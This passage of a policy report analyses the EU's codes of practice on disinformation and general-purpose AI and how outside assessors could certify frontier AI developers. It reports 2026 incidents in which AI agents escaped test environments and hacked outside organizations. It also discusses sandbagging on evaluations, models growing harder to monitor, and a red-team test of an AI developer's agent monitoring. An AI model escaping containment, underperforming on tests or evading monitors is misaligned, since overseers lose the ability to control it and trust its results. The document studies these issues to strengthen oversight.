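The indicators are better at measuring what a platform did than whether it worked. A platform might report removing a million fake accounts while users saw as much disinformation as before. The signatories promised to develop further indicators of the code's overall effect and have published a first set. The Commission calls the code an effective tool, but its page about the code cites no figures to support this. The clearest official judgment of how well signatories delivered on their commitments is still the Commission's review of the 2018 version, which led to the rewrite.

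The code gained a legal role through the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. In October 2024, signatories asked for an assessment of the code under the act, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*. The Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed it on February 13, 2025, effective July 1.

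Full adherence may now count as an appropriate way for a very large platform to reduce these risks, EUbusiness reported. The commitments also became part of these platforms' annual independent audit, according to ANCOM, Romania's communications regulator. Outside auditors therefore have to examine work that platforms had previously reported on themselves. The DSA allows fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide revenue for breaking the act, but not for breaking the code alone.

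The Code of Practice on Disinformation remains voluntary. By February 2025 it had 42 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok but not X, according to Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part*. X left the code in 2023, when it was still called Twitter. The company still has to reduce the risks that the Digital Services Act covers, but it can choose other ways to do so.

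A company can also stay signed up to the code but drop the commitments it finds hardest. Recognition of the code makes this more tempting, because auditors now check whether companies meet the commitments they keep. The Commission can discourage this by giving credit only for full adherence, as long as it does not let each company define what "full" means.

### Which features went with better performance

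| Code | Law behind it | Who checks | Evidence of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch private investigators, before the audits | Privacy law and licensing rules | Trade association, mainly after complaints | An outside evaluation found widespread violations |
| EU Cloud Code | GDPR | Accredited monitoring body, at least yearly | Little public information on violations |
| Disinformation code, 2018 | None that recognized the code | Signatories reported on themselves | The Commission found shortcomings |
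| Disinformation code, since July 2025 | DSA | Independent auditors, yearly | Recognition is too recent for a clear verdict |

A binding law seems to have been most useful in getting companies to negotiate. Dutch banks spent five years on a code because the privacy law applied to them anyway and they needed to know what it meant. The largest platforms had a similar reason to seek recognition for the disinformation code once the DSA imposed duties on them.

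But violations of the Dutch private investigators' code were common even though it was legally binding. At the industry's request, the government had made the code a condition of investigators' licenses, so even firms outside the association had to follow it. According to the evaluation, investigators broke the code partly because they thought they were unlikely to be caught, which suggests that a severe penalty does little without regular checks.

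Measurable commitments helped the evaluators expose the failure. The investigators' code required two investigators and a recording at each interview, and the evaluators found that firms broke these rules nearly two-thirds of the time. They could not have measured compliance with a duty to interview people fairly as precisely. An AI code would benefit from similarly measurable rules, such as a deadline for repairing a known weakness.

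Of the four features, independent monitoring has the strongest support, but mostly because of the damage done by its absence. There is no evidence yet from these codes that accredited monitors improve companies' behavior. The effect of heavy fines is also uncertain, since the Dutch authority could not impose them and the DSA's penalties have backed the disinformation code only since 2025.

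## Writing a code for frontier AI, as the EU did

Since July 10, 2025, the EU has had a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. It details duties that the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, states in a few lines. The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) classifies the code as a co-regulatory instrument, but the European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers itself, without a private program operator.

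### The duties behind the code

Article 53 of the act applies to every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Each company must document its model for the authorities and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

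Article 55 adds four duties for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Their developers must:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would;
- assess and reduce its systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack.

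The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

Article 55 does not say how much testing is enough or how low the risk must be, and a developer that guesses wrong could be fined. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Northgate, the hypothetical developer, had revenue of €20 billion, it could owe €600 million. California can seek at most $1 million per violation. Northgate therefore has far more reason to want certainty about the AI Act than about any of the three state laws.

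### What signing gives a developer

A developer can show that it complies with these articles in three ways:

| Route | Who writes the requirements | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Independent experts, in a process that the AI Office organizes | The developer may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance |
| Harmonized standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | The authorities presume that the developer meets the duties the standard covers |
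| Other adequate means | The developer | The developer has to persuade the Commission |

If Northgate followed a harmonized standard, it would get a "presumption of conformity", meaning the Commission would have to start from the conclusion that Northgate complied. The code creates no such presumption, although Northgate can learn from it what officials will accept. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.56*, developers may rely on an approved code only until a harmonized standard replaces it.

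The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than other companies have. In practice, a company that doesn't sign has to explain why its own methods are adequate, perhaps by comparing them with the code point by point. The AI Act also requires the Commission to take code commitments into account when it sets a fine.

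People harmed by a developer that has signed the code can still sue it, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products released after December 9, 2026, expressly covers software. Most of the leading developers have signed the code even though it leaves claims for damages intact, whereas the first version of California's SB 813 would have taken such claims away.

Article 56, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, provides for two forms of official recognition. The AI Office and the AI Board, on which national governments sit, must assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish their conclusion. The Commission may also approve the code through an implementing act, which gives it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Commission and the board have found the general-purpose code adequate. The Commission does not appear to have adopted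 an implementing act, and it is unclear how much one would add, since companies could still comply another way.

As a fallback, *Article 56* also let the Commission impose common rules itself if the drafters did not finish an adequate code by August 2, 2025. A developer that refused to negotiate therefore risked facing detailed rules it had no part in writing. The GDPR put no similar pressure on industries to propose codes of conduct, which may help explain why so few did.

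### How the experts wrote it

Trade associations write the GDPR's codes, but the Commission appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the one for frontier AI. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, those responsible for its Safety and Security chapter describe themselves as experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. They included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

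Three working groups prepared the safety chapter, covering risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. Another group handled transparency and copyright. Roughly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment on the drafts, which came out in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gave them less than three weeks, until March 30, to submit written comments.

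The final text came out ten weeks after the act's deadline of May 2, 2025, and developers saw it only about three weeks before their duties began. The drafting took nine months, which is still fast for an agreement of this kind, given that Dutch banks spent five years on their privacy code.

### What changed between drafts

The second draft attached key performance indicators to its requirements so that outsiders could measure whether a company had kept its promises, but the chairs removed them from the third. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that the chairs sharpened the reporting commitments instead, and that readers should not expect indicators in the final code. Fixed indicators might have gone out of date quickly, but precise rules are easier to check, as the evaluation of Dutch private investigators showed. Much of the EU code asks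 for "appropriate" or "adequate" measures, and companies can argue at length about what those words require.

The drafters also changed which risks every developer has to assess. The second draft included large-scale illegal discrimination among them. The third moved it to a list of further risks for developers to consider, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act protested that this narrowed the law. The final code falls between the two drafts. Developers have to consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but they decide for themselves whether their model poses one.

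The number of safety commitments fell from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final code. The drop is weak evidence of how strict the code is, because the drafters merged some commitments. For example, they made a separate commitment not to retaliate against employees who report problems part of a measure on the company's attitude to risk.

### Did the developers get privileged access?

In April 2025, two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused the Commission of giving the largest technology companies privileged access to the drafting. The Commission had invited model providers to their own workshops with the chairs. Most other participants had to make their case in written comments and in online meetings with hundreds of others.

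The Commission had announced the workshops at the start. It reasoned that the companies that would have to carry out the code could best say what was workable. It promised to share minutes with the other participants. Everyone could comment on each draft, and the independent chairs decided what to write. The Dutch privacy authority had less control over its codes because industry drafted them.

Nobody seriously disputes that access was unequal, but it is harder to judge whether this changed the text. Developers had reason to welcome two changes, the dropping of the indicators and the lower prominence of discrimination, but the chairs may have had other reasons for each. The developers also lost some arguments. Google signed but complained that parts of the code could slow releases or expose trade secrets, and Meta refused to sign. Their complaints are only weak evidence that the code is strict,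 since companies tend to ask for more than they expect to get.

Minutes of the workshops can settle the question only if they record what each company asked for. A future drafting body could publish those requests alongside the changes made to the text and the chairs' reason for each change. Developers could still discuss sensitive details about their models in private, but they would have to request weaker or stronger rules in public.

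### The safety chapter as a procedure

The chapter itself, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, sets out a process rather than a list of banned models. Suppose Northgate wants to release a model in the EU that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. It would go through these steps:

1. Write a framework. Northgate explains how it will assess and reduce systemic risks, and gives the AI Office a copy.
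2. Identify the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also has to look for others.
3. Analyze each risk. Northgate gathers outside research, tests the model, works out how it could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Independent external evaluators test the model too.
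4. Decide whether each risk is acceptable. Northgate compares the results with limits that it set in its framework.
5. Reduce the risk. It might train the model to refuse dangerous requests or release it only to vetted customers at first. It must also protect the model from thieves, including its own employees.
6. Report to the AI Office. By the day of release, Northgate submits a report on the model that explains why it considers the risks acceptable.
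7. Keep watching. Northgate monitors the model after release, updates the report, and tells the AI Office about serious incidents.

In the fourth step, Northgate decides whether to put the model on sale. Suppose it committed in its framework not to release a model that can complete half of a set of 200 hacking tasks unless it adds extra safeguards. The code also requires a safety margin, because tests can miss some of what a model can do. If Northgate chose a margin of ten percentage points, it would have to act at 40 percent. A model that completed 84 tasks, or 42 percent, would be above that lower limit, so Northgate would have to strengthen its safeguards and assess the model again before release.

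But the code leaves the limit to Northgate, which chose 50 percent and could have chosen 80. California's SB 53 has the same weakness. The EU's version is stronger because Northgate has to justify its choice to an office that can demand changes. This helps only if the office has the staff and confidence to say a limit is too high.

The AI Office also does not approve releases in advance. The code lets Northgate send its report on the day it releases the model, or up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. So the code mostly helps officials find bad decisions after the developer has made them.

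Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the type of harm. Northgate has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. California allows 15 days for most incidents.

### Exceptions and discretion

Northgate can skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when it shows that a model is at least as safe as one it has already fully assessed. This makes sense for small updates, but it could also exempt a long series of them unless officials check their combined effect. The second is when Northgate searches early for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

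When the code came out, developers had no official test of whether an evaluator was qualified or independent. A year later, in July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organizations with a proposal for scoring evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says an evaluator should have expertise in the relevant risk and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. It describes these criteria as the office's current views, which may change. An American agency licensing IVOs could use the criteria once they are final, even if it doesn't adopt the rest of the code.

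The security rules also have an exception for models less capable than one that anybody can already download. Developers need not protect these models from theft, because a thief would gain little from them.

Other gaps result from unclear wording. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, points out that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, which gives developers some leeway. Commitment 8, on who within the company is responsible for risk, caused enough doubt that the European Commission published a separate legal analysis of it. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer has to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance. The analysis came out in October 2026, about 15 months after the code, and until then signatories had been working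 out for themselves what they had promised.

### Who signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Many of the others are smaller companies for which the safety chapter probably matters little, because it applies only to the few developers of the most advanced models. Companies can sign at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

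Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the act's transparency and copyright duties. Because companies could sign individual chapters, xAI committed to the one on catastrophic risk, when it might have rejected the code as a single package. This option also lets a company avoid the chapter it finds most burdensome.

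Meta had still not signed the code by July 2026, Tech Policy Press reported. When it refused a year earlier, Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. This objection is serious in principle, because a code meant to explain a law should not add to it. But Article 55 is so general that reasonable people can disagree about where explaining it ends and adding to it begins. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, three leading Chinese developers, are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories.

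The companies that refused are still bound by the law. Meta has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as OpenAI and faces the same maximum fine. This is the main difference between the EU's arrangement and a safe harbor based on uncertain tort law, where a company that stays out may have no clear duty.

### The first months of enforcement

Developers' duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Until then, the AI Office could only engage with companies informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The EU has since postponed some of the act's other duties. For example, the requirement to assess how high-risk AI systems affect fundamental rights now applies from December 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*) instead of August 2026. The EU did not postpone the start of enforcement for general-purpose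 models.

Two incidents gave the AI Office a difficult first case. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic said its Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. By July 31, the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies had signed the code, under which every developer is supposed to assess four risks, including loss of control and cyberattacks.

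On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

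The office then pressed OpenAI and Anthropic harder. Both had voluntarily handed over documents, but officials found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says officials asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk adds that officials asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

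Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not announced a fine and does not seem to have published an assessment of how well any signatory follows the code.

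### Does the act reach a developer's own tests?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, which could block an investigation. Both incidents happened during tests, so legal experts questioned in October whether the act covered them. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

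OpenAI filed a serious incident report, though *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the act may not have required one. It is reassuring that OpenAI was willing to report, but a program should not depend on that willingness.

Under the code, signatories commit to managing systemic risk throughout a model's life, including during development. A company could therefore break a commitment in the code without violating the act. The Commission can fine it only for violating the act, so breaking that commitment might carry no penalty. Designers elsewhere can avoid this problem by making the underlying law cover everything they want the code to cover. California's SB 53 partly does this by requiring large developers to report on the risks of models they use internally.

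A court might still read the exemption narrowly, because it does not cover testing in real-world conditions and the agents attacked real organizations. However, neither company meant to test its model on them.

### Can the AI Office check what it receives?

The Commission has considerable powers on paper. It can evaluate a model itself and demand better safeguards. In extreme cases, it can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", a spokesman said in September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). American legislators have spent much of 2026 arguing over whether to create similar powers.

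But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who have other jobs. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could help it learn about tests and models that outsiders never see.

In November 2026, three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. According to Uuk, they want the EU to develop the means to verify companies' claims about their computing use and test results. They have a strong point. In July, OpenAI published its own account of how its practices fit the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).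 The public cannot compare that account with the full reports OpenAI gives the AI Office, because the code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only when needed to deal with systemic risk.

The EU has no equivalent of Ashby, the hypothetical program operator. External evaluators test a model, but no private body is accountable to the government for checking that the whole company follows the code. The AI Office may manage without one because it has so few developers to supervise. It then doesn't have to oversee an assessor paid by the companies it assesses, but supervision depends entirely on its own small staff.

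### Keeping the code up to date

The AI Act directs the AI Office to encourage revisions of the code where appropriate, and the Commission expects to review it at least every two years. The first review would therefore be due by July 2027. The July 2025 text still applies, although developers have released several generations of models since.

The code is less outdated than its date suggests. It listed loss of control as a risk a year before the agents escaped, and it lets developers choose the tests so that methods can improve without a new text. A code that specified the best hacking test of 2025 would be of little use now. The drawback of this flexibility is that developers and officials have to work out the details as they go along.

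They do much of this in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. Its fourth meeting, on July 17, 2026, covered measures on model safety, systemic risk and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Guidance from these meetings can appear within months, whereas the code took nine months to write. But the taskforce consists of the companies that have to follow the rules, so the complaint about privileged access could return in a setting that attracts much less attention. The AI Office could reduce this danger by publishing draft interpretations for outside comment before settling them.

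Some problems will probably require a new version of the code. If models become harder to monitor, developers may no longer be able to rely on the tests and monitoring that support their reports, and guidance on filling in those reports will not help much. A stricter code might lose signatories, since companies are free to leave. Those that left would still have to satisfy Article 55, and the Commission could ask them why their own methods were as good as the new code.

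## Testing whether a developer meets the code

An assessor's certificate could mean that a developer follows its own frontier AI framework, that the framework is adequate, or that a particular model is safe enough to use or release. One of these can be true when another is false. For example, Northgate could follow its framework perfectly even if its limit on hacking ability was far too high.

### Three things a certificate could mean

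| Meaning of the certificate | Evidence the assessor needs | How well current methods work |
|---|---|---|
| The developer follows its framework | Test logs, release decisions, incident records, staff interviews | Fairly well, if the assessor sees the original records |
| The framework is adequate | The developer's reasons for its limits, its analysis of how harm could happen, other developers' practices | Poorly, because assessors have no agreed standard |
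| The model is safe enough | Tests of dangerous capabilities, attacks on the safeguards, knowledge of who will use the model | Well enough to find some dangers, but not to rule them out |

A compliance audit checks whether a developer follows its framework, and Illinois will require one every year. Ashby could pick ten of Northgate's release decisions, check that the required tests took place before each release, and rerun a few of those tests.

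An adequacy assessment is harder. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an online post about New York's law, calls it arguably the most important kind of assessment but says no authoritative standard exists. In a safe harbor program, the approved code could supply the standard. But if the code lets developers set their own limits, as the EU's does, Ashby has to rely on its own judgment, and another assessor might disagree.

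Deciding whether a model is safe enough is only partly technical. Tests may measure how often a model helps an attacker, but someone still has to decide how much of that help the public should accept. The agency should set that limit, or a private assessor will in effect set it.

### What to assess

Ashby first has to decide whether to assess Northgate or one of its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for assessing the whole company. The paper has more than 40 co-authors, including Ball and staff of several organizations that test AI models. It points out that a developer runs many models at once, and its public chatbot may have better safeguards than an internal research model or a version built for one customer. If the company protects its models badly, a thief can also steal one and run it without any safeguards.

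But a certificate for the whole company could shield Northgate from lawsuits over a model that nobody had tested. A program could require approval of both the company and each model, so that Northgate was protected only for approved models, and only while its company-wide practices also passed.

Ashby should also look at internal use, since AI agents attacked outside organizations during OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests in 2026. Anthropic (2026) proposes to governments that developers publish a risk report every six months, covering every model they offer to outsiders and any "substantially riskier" model they use internally. Developers would presumably decide which internal models were substantially riskier, so Ashby would need a full list of internal models to check those decisions.

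Assessments also need to cover the right risks. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, warns that a badly designed system could miss the most consequential risks or protect companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025), Miranda Bogen, who runs CDT's AI Governance Lab, says useful assessment requires conditions such as clear goals, specific metrics and a mix of methods. Without them, she argues, companies can satisfy an assessor by ticking boxes.

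CDT also objects that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks and may overlook civil rights. A program can reasonably limit itself to catastrophic risks if, as Ball wants, its legal protection covers only the risks the code addresses.

### How much access the assessor needs

By September 2026, key AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). How much an assessor can learn depends on what that access includes. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, meaning how confident one can be in an assessor's conclusions.

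| Level | Duration | What the assessor gets | Estimated cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| Moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, decision records, interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
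| High | Several years | All models, relevant staff and safety decisions, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| Very high | Continuous | The same, plus short-notice inspections and checks on computing hardware | Several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought limited assurance was already feasible and expected moderate assurance to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought high assurance might be possible in early 2027 and very high assurance in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They recommended limited assurance as a minimum for frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

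A limited assessment seems too weak to justify taking away the hospital's claim against Northgate. Ashby would test the model but largely take Northgate's word about its monitoring for misuse, which Northgate had neglected. In a moderate assessment, Ashby could read the monitoring records and interview the people who respond to alerts. Brundage and colleagues warn that trading a broad liability shield for shallow audits would make almost everyone worse off. Anthropic goes further, saying that complying with a federal regime should not in itself give a developer a safe harbor or a presumption against liability.

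Deep access also creates a security risk, because a model might be easier to steal from Ashby than from Northgate. Ashby's staff could work at Northgate's offices or on computers that Northgate monitors, but then Northgate might see the tests. Special computing environments can in principle keep each side's secrets from the other. OpenMined has tried its version with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

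If Northgate withholds a record without a good reason, Ashby should draw an unfavorable conclusion, as auditors in other fields do. A confidentiality agreement should not stop Ashby from showing the agency what it found.

### Testing the model and its safeguards

Before it runs any tests, Ashby should write down what it will measure and what would count as a pass, so that it cannot change the standard afterwards. It would test the model without safeguards to learn what a criminal could do if the safeguards failed. Then it would restore them and attack them as a determined criminal would.

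Northgate should agree not to keep Ashby's questions or train models on them. Ashby can also hide distinctive text among the questions and check later whether a Northgate model has learned it. Ashby would repeat some of Northgate's own tests to detect selective reporting.

Ashby also has to confirm that it is testing the system customers use. That system's behavior can change even when the models stay the same, for example if the developer loosens a filter, adds a tool, or changes the rules for which model answers a request.

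Developers also bring in outside testers for extra expertise, or for extra staff during intensive testing (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). These testers may do excellent work, but their job is mainly to help the company, so a program should not accept their work as an independent assessment.

For security, RAND researchers Mitch and colleagues offer approaches of varying strictness. Under their government-enforced approach, a developer registers its AI models, assesses itself, receives a risk tier and submits a security plan. Officials review the plan, inspect the premises and try to break into the company's systems. The industry-led approach relies on regular scans for weaknesses and a periodic outside audit. A safe harbor program could combine the two by having Ashby audit Northgate's security and government testers attempt the break-ins. The testers probably know more than Ashby about how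 foreign intelligence services steal technology.

### A three-week test at Anthropic

A small team can learn a lot from an assessment. For example, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, with substantial access to internal information and staff. METR (2026) reported several new vulnerabilities, some since patched, and concluded that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model.

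A single outside researcher can find real problems in a few weeks, even at a company that takes safety seriously enough to invite the test. But the researcher examined only some of Anthropic's systems, and the conclusion concerned one report about one model. Anthropic also cooperated throughout, and the same work might have taken much longer at a less willing company. An assessor could use a test like this to certify those systems, but not the whole company.

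Government testers have had some success too. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which British and American officials found safety problems before a model's release and the developers dealt with them. These cases are evidence that assessments are useful, but weaker evidence that a model that passes is safe.

### Why a pass is weak evidence

A test can only sample what a model might do. Suppose Ashby tries 1,000 ways of getting a model to help with hacking, and all of them fail. If those were a random sample of what criminals will try, Ashby could be 95 percent confident that fewer than three in 1,000 of their attempts would succeed, which still allows almost 3,000 successes in a million attempts. Criminals also don't choose their methods at random, and once one of them finds a method that works, others can copy it.

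A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Brundage and colleagues warn about "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly to stay below a safety limit. Suppose Ashby thinks that there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that its tests would reveal the ability 60 percent of the time. A pass would lower the chance to about 4 percent. If the model recognizes most of the tests, so that they would reveal the ability only 20 percent of the time, a pass would lower the chance only to about 8 percent. Studying the model's internal workings might help Ashby detect sandbagging, which is another reason to want more than limited access.

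Choosing what to measure is a more basic difficulty. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. For example, a model might do badly on a set of hacking puzzles but still be very useful to a criminal who knows which parts of an attack to give it.

A failed test is much stronger evidence than a pass. If a model carries out a realistic attack even once, Ashby knows that it can. Current tests are therefore better at showing that a developer does not deserve a certificate than at showing that it does.

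### Findings and repairs

Ashby should show Northgate a draft of its findings so that the company can correct factual errors. Ashby should also keep a record of Northgate's objections and its own replies, so that the agency can see whether Northgate persuaded Ashby to drop an inconvenient finding.

Sorting the problems by urgency would help. Ashby might require Northgate to repair a serious weakness before receiving a certificate, allow 60 days for a lesser one, and list the rest as advice. Ashby would rerun the relevant test after each repair. The FRONTIER Act requires less, since a developer must respond to a bad report but need not repair anything.

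Bogen has said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Withholding a certificate is one such tool, but it works only on a developer that wants one. The government-enforced model that Mitch and colleagues describe also includes rising penalties, suspension of operations and public disclosure of failures. Anthropic suggests an agency could fine developers, block new releases until they correct a violation and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

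### What to publish

Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluator would publish its own review of the developer's risk report. The evaluator would say whether the analysis was rigorous, whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed about the level of risk. The developer generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, except to protect confidential information. Brundage and colleagues would let the company publish a summary if the auditor confirmed that it was fair. The board, and in some cases regulators, would see the full report. Anthropic's version seems better for a safe harbor, because people who may lose the right to sue should be able to read the evaluator's own account.

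Ashby might honestly write something like this:

> Between October 5 and December 18, Ashby assessed Northgate's practices and version 4 of its model, with the tools and safeguards listed below. Northgate's framework meets the approved code, and Northgate followed it in the 12 release decisions that Ashby examined. The model completed 30 percent of 200 hacking tasks with its safeguards removed and none with them in place. Ashby did not examine versions built for individual customers and cannot rule out deliberate concealment.

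This would be more useful in court than a seal reading "certified safe", because a judge hearing the hospital's case could tell whether Ashby had examined the model and the safeguard that failed.

### When a certificate should lapse

Brundage and colleagues would set the timing of each check by how quickly the thing being checked changes. An assessor might review a company's management and security once or twice a year, review them again after a major release or incident, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change at any time. A certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level if the facts behind it changed materially. They acknowledge that experts do not yet agree on how large a change should trigger a new assessment.

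Anthropic proposes that a developer must publish new safety documentation when a model is materially more capable than any it has deployed before, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. If the same test were used for certificates, a developer could make a series of small improvements, none of them material compared with the one before, without triggering it. The six-monthly risk reports should reveal some of this cumulative change, but a court might need to know whether a certificate was valid on a particular day between reports.

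Suppose instead that Ashby compares each update with the version it last fully assessed. It reassesses the model if the hacking score has risen by more than five percentage points, the safeguards are weaker or the model has a new tool. Northgate's certificate runs from January 1 to December 31, and its framework requires extra safeguards once a model reaches 40 percent.

| Date | What Northgate changes | Hacking score | Effect on the certificate |
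|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | Nothing yet | 30% | Covers the original version |
| March 1 | Retrains the model to write better | 33% | Ashby runs its automated tests before release, and coverage continues |
| June 1 | Retrains it again | 36% | Ashby reassesses the model and covers the new version from June 29 |
| September 1 | Builds a tool that lets the model run programs on the internet | 52% | Northgate adds safeguards, and Ashby covers the tool from October 13 |

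The March and June updates each raise the score by three percentage points, which is only six tasks out of 200 and could be partly luck. But the June version scores six points higher than the version Ashby assessed, so it needs a new assessment. If Ashby compared each version only with the one before, it would reassess neither.

Northgate doesn't retrain the model in September, so a program that reassessed only newly trained models would miss the biggest increase of the year. Because the score is now above 40 percent, Northgate decides to offer the tool only to customers it has vetted. Ashby spends six weeks testing whether other people can get around that restriction.

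Northgate's protection depends on which version is used and when. If it releases the June update immediately and a criminal uses that version to break into the hospital on June 10, the certificate does not protect Northgate, though it would if the criminal used the March version that day. Northgate can wait four weeks for protection or release the update without it. In a competitive market it may often choose not to wait, so the program will affect the timing of releases only if the protection is valuable.

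The two reassessments should not extend the certificate beyond December 31. They cover the model and its tools, but by then Ashby's review of Northgate's management and security would be a year old. The certificate also needs conditions on the company's conduct. In the original example, Northgate's cut to its monitoring put the hospital in more danger but would not have changed the model's hacking score. Northgate should have to report such a cut before making it, and Ashby should be able to check the monitoring records without warning.

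### Whether there are enough assessors

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest companies. To fall in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, a developer must spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years. An assessment costing $3 million a year would add about 0.1 percent to that minimum.

Finding qualified assessors may be harder. Suppose a full assessment takes eight specialists four months, and reassessments take the same team three more months each year. Five developers would then need 280 months of work a year, or about 23 people working full time. Together, those people would need to understand biology, hacking, company security and how developers train models. Many of the people who know most about frontier AI own shares in the companies that need assessing. Developers may also release models at about the same time, so the work could arrive all at once.

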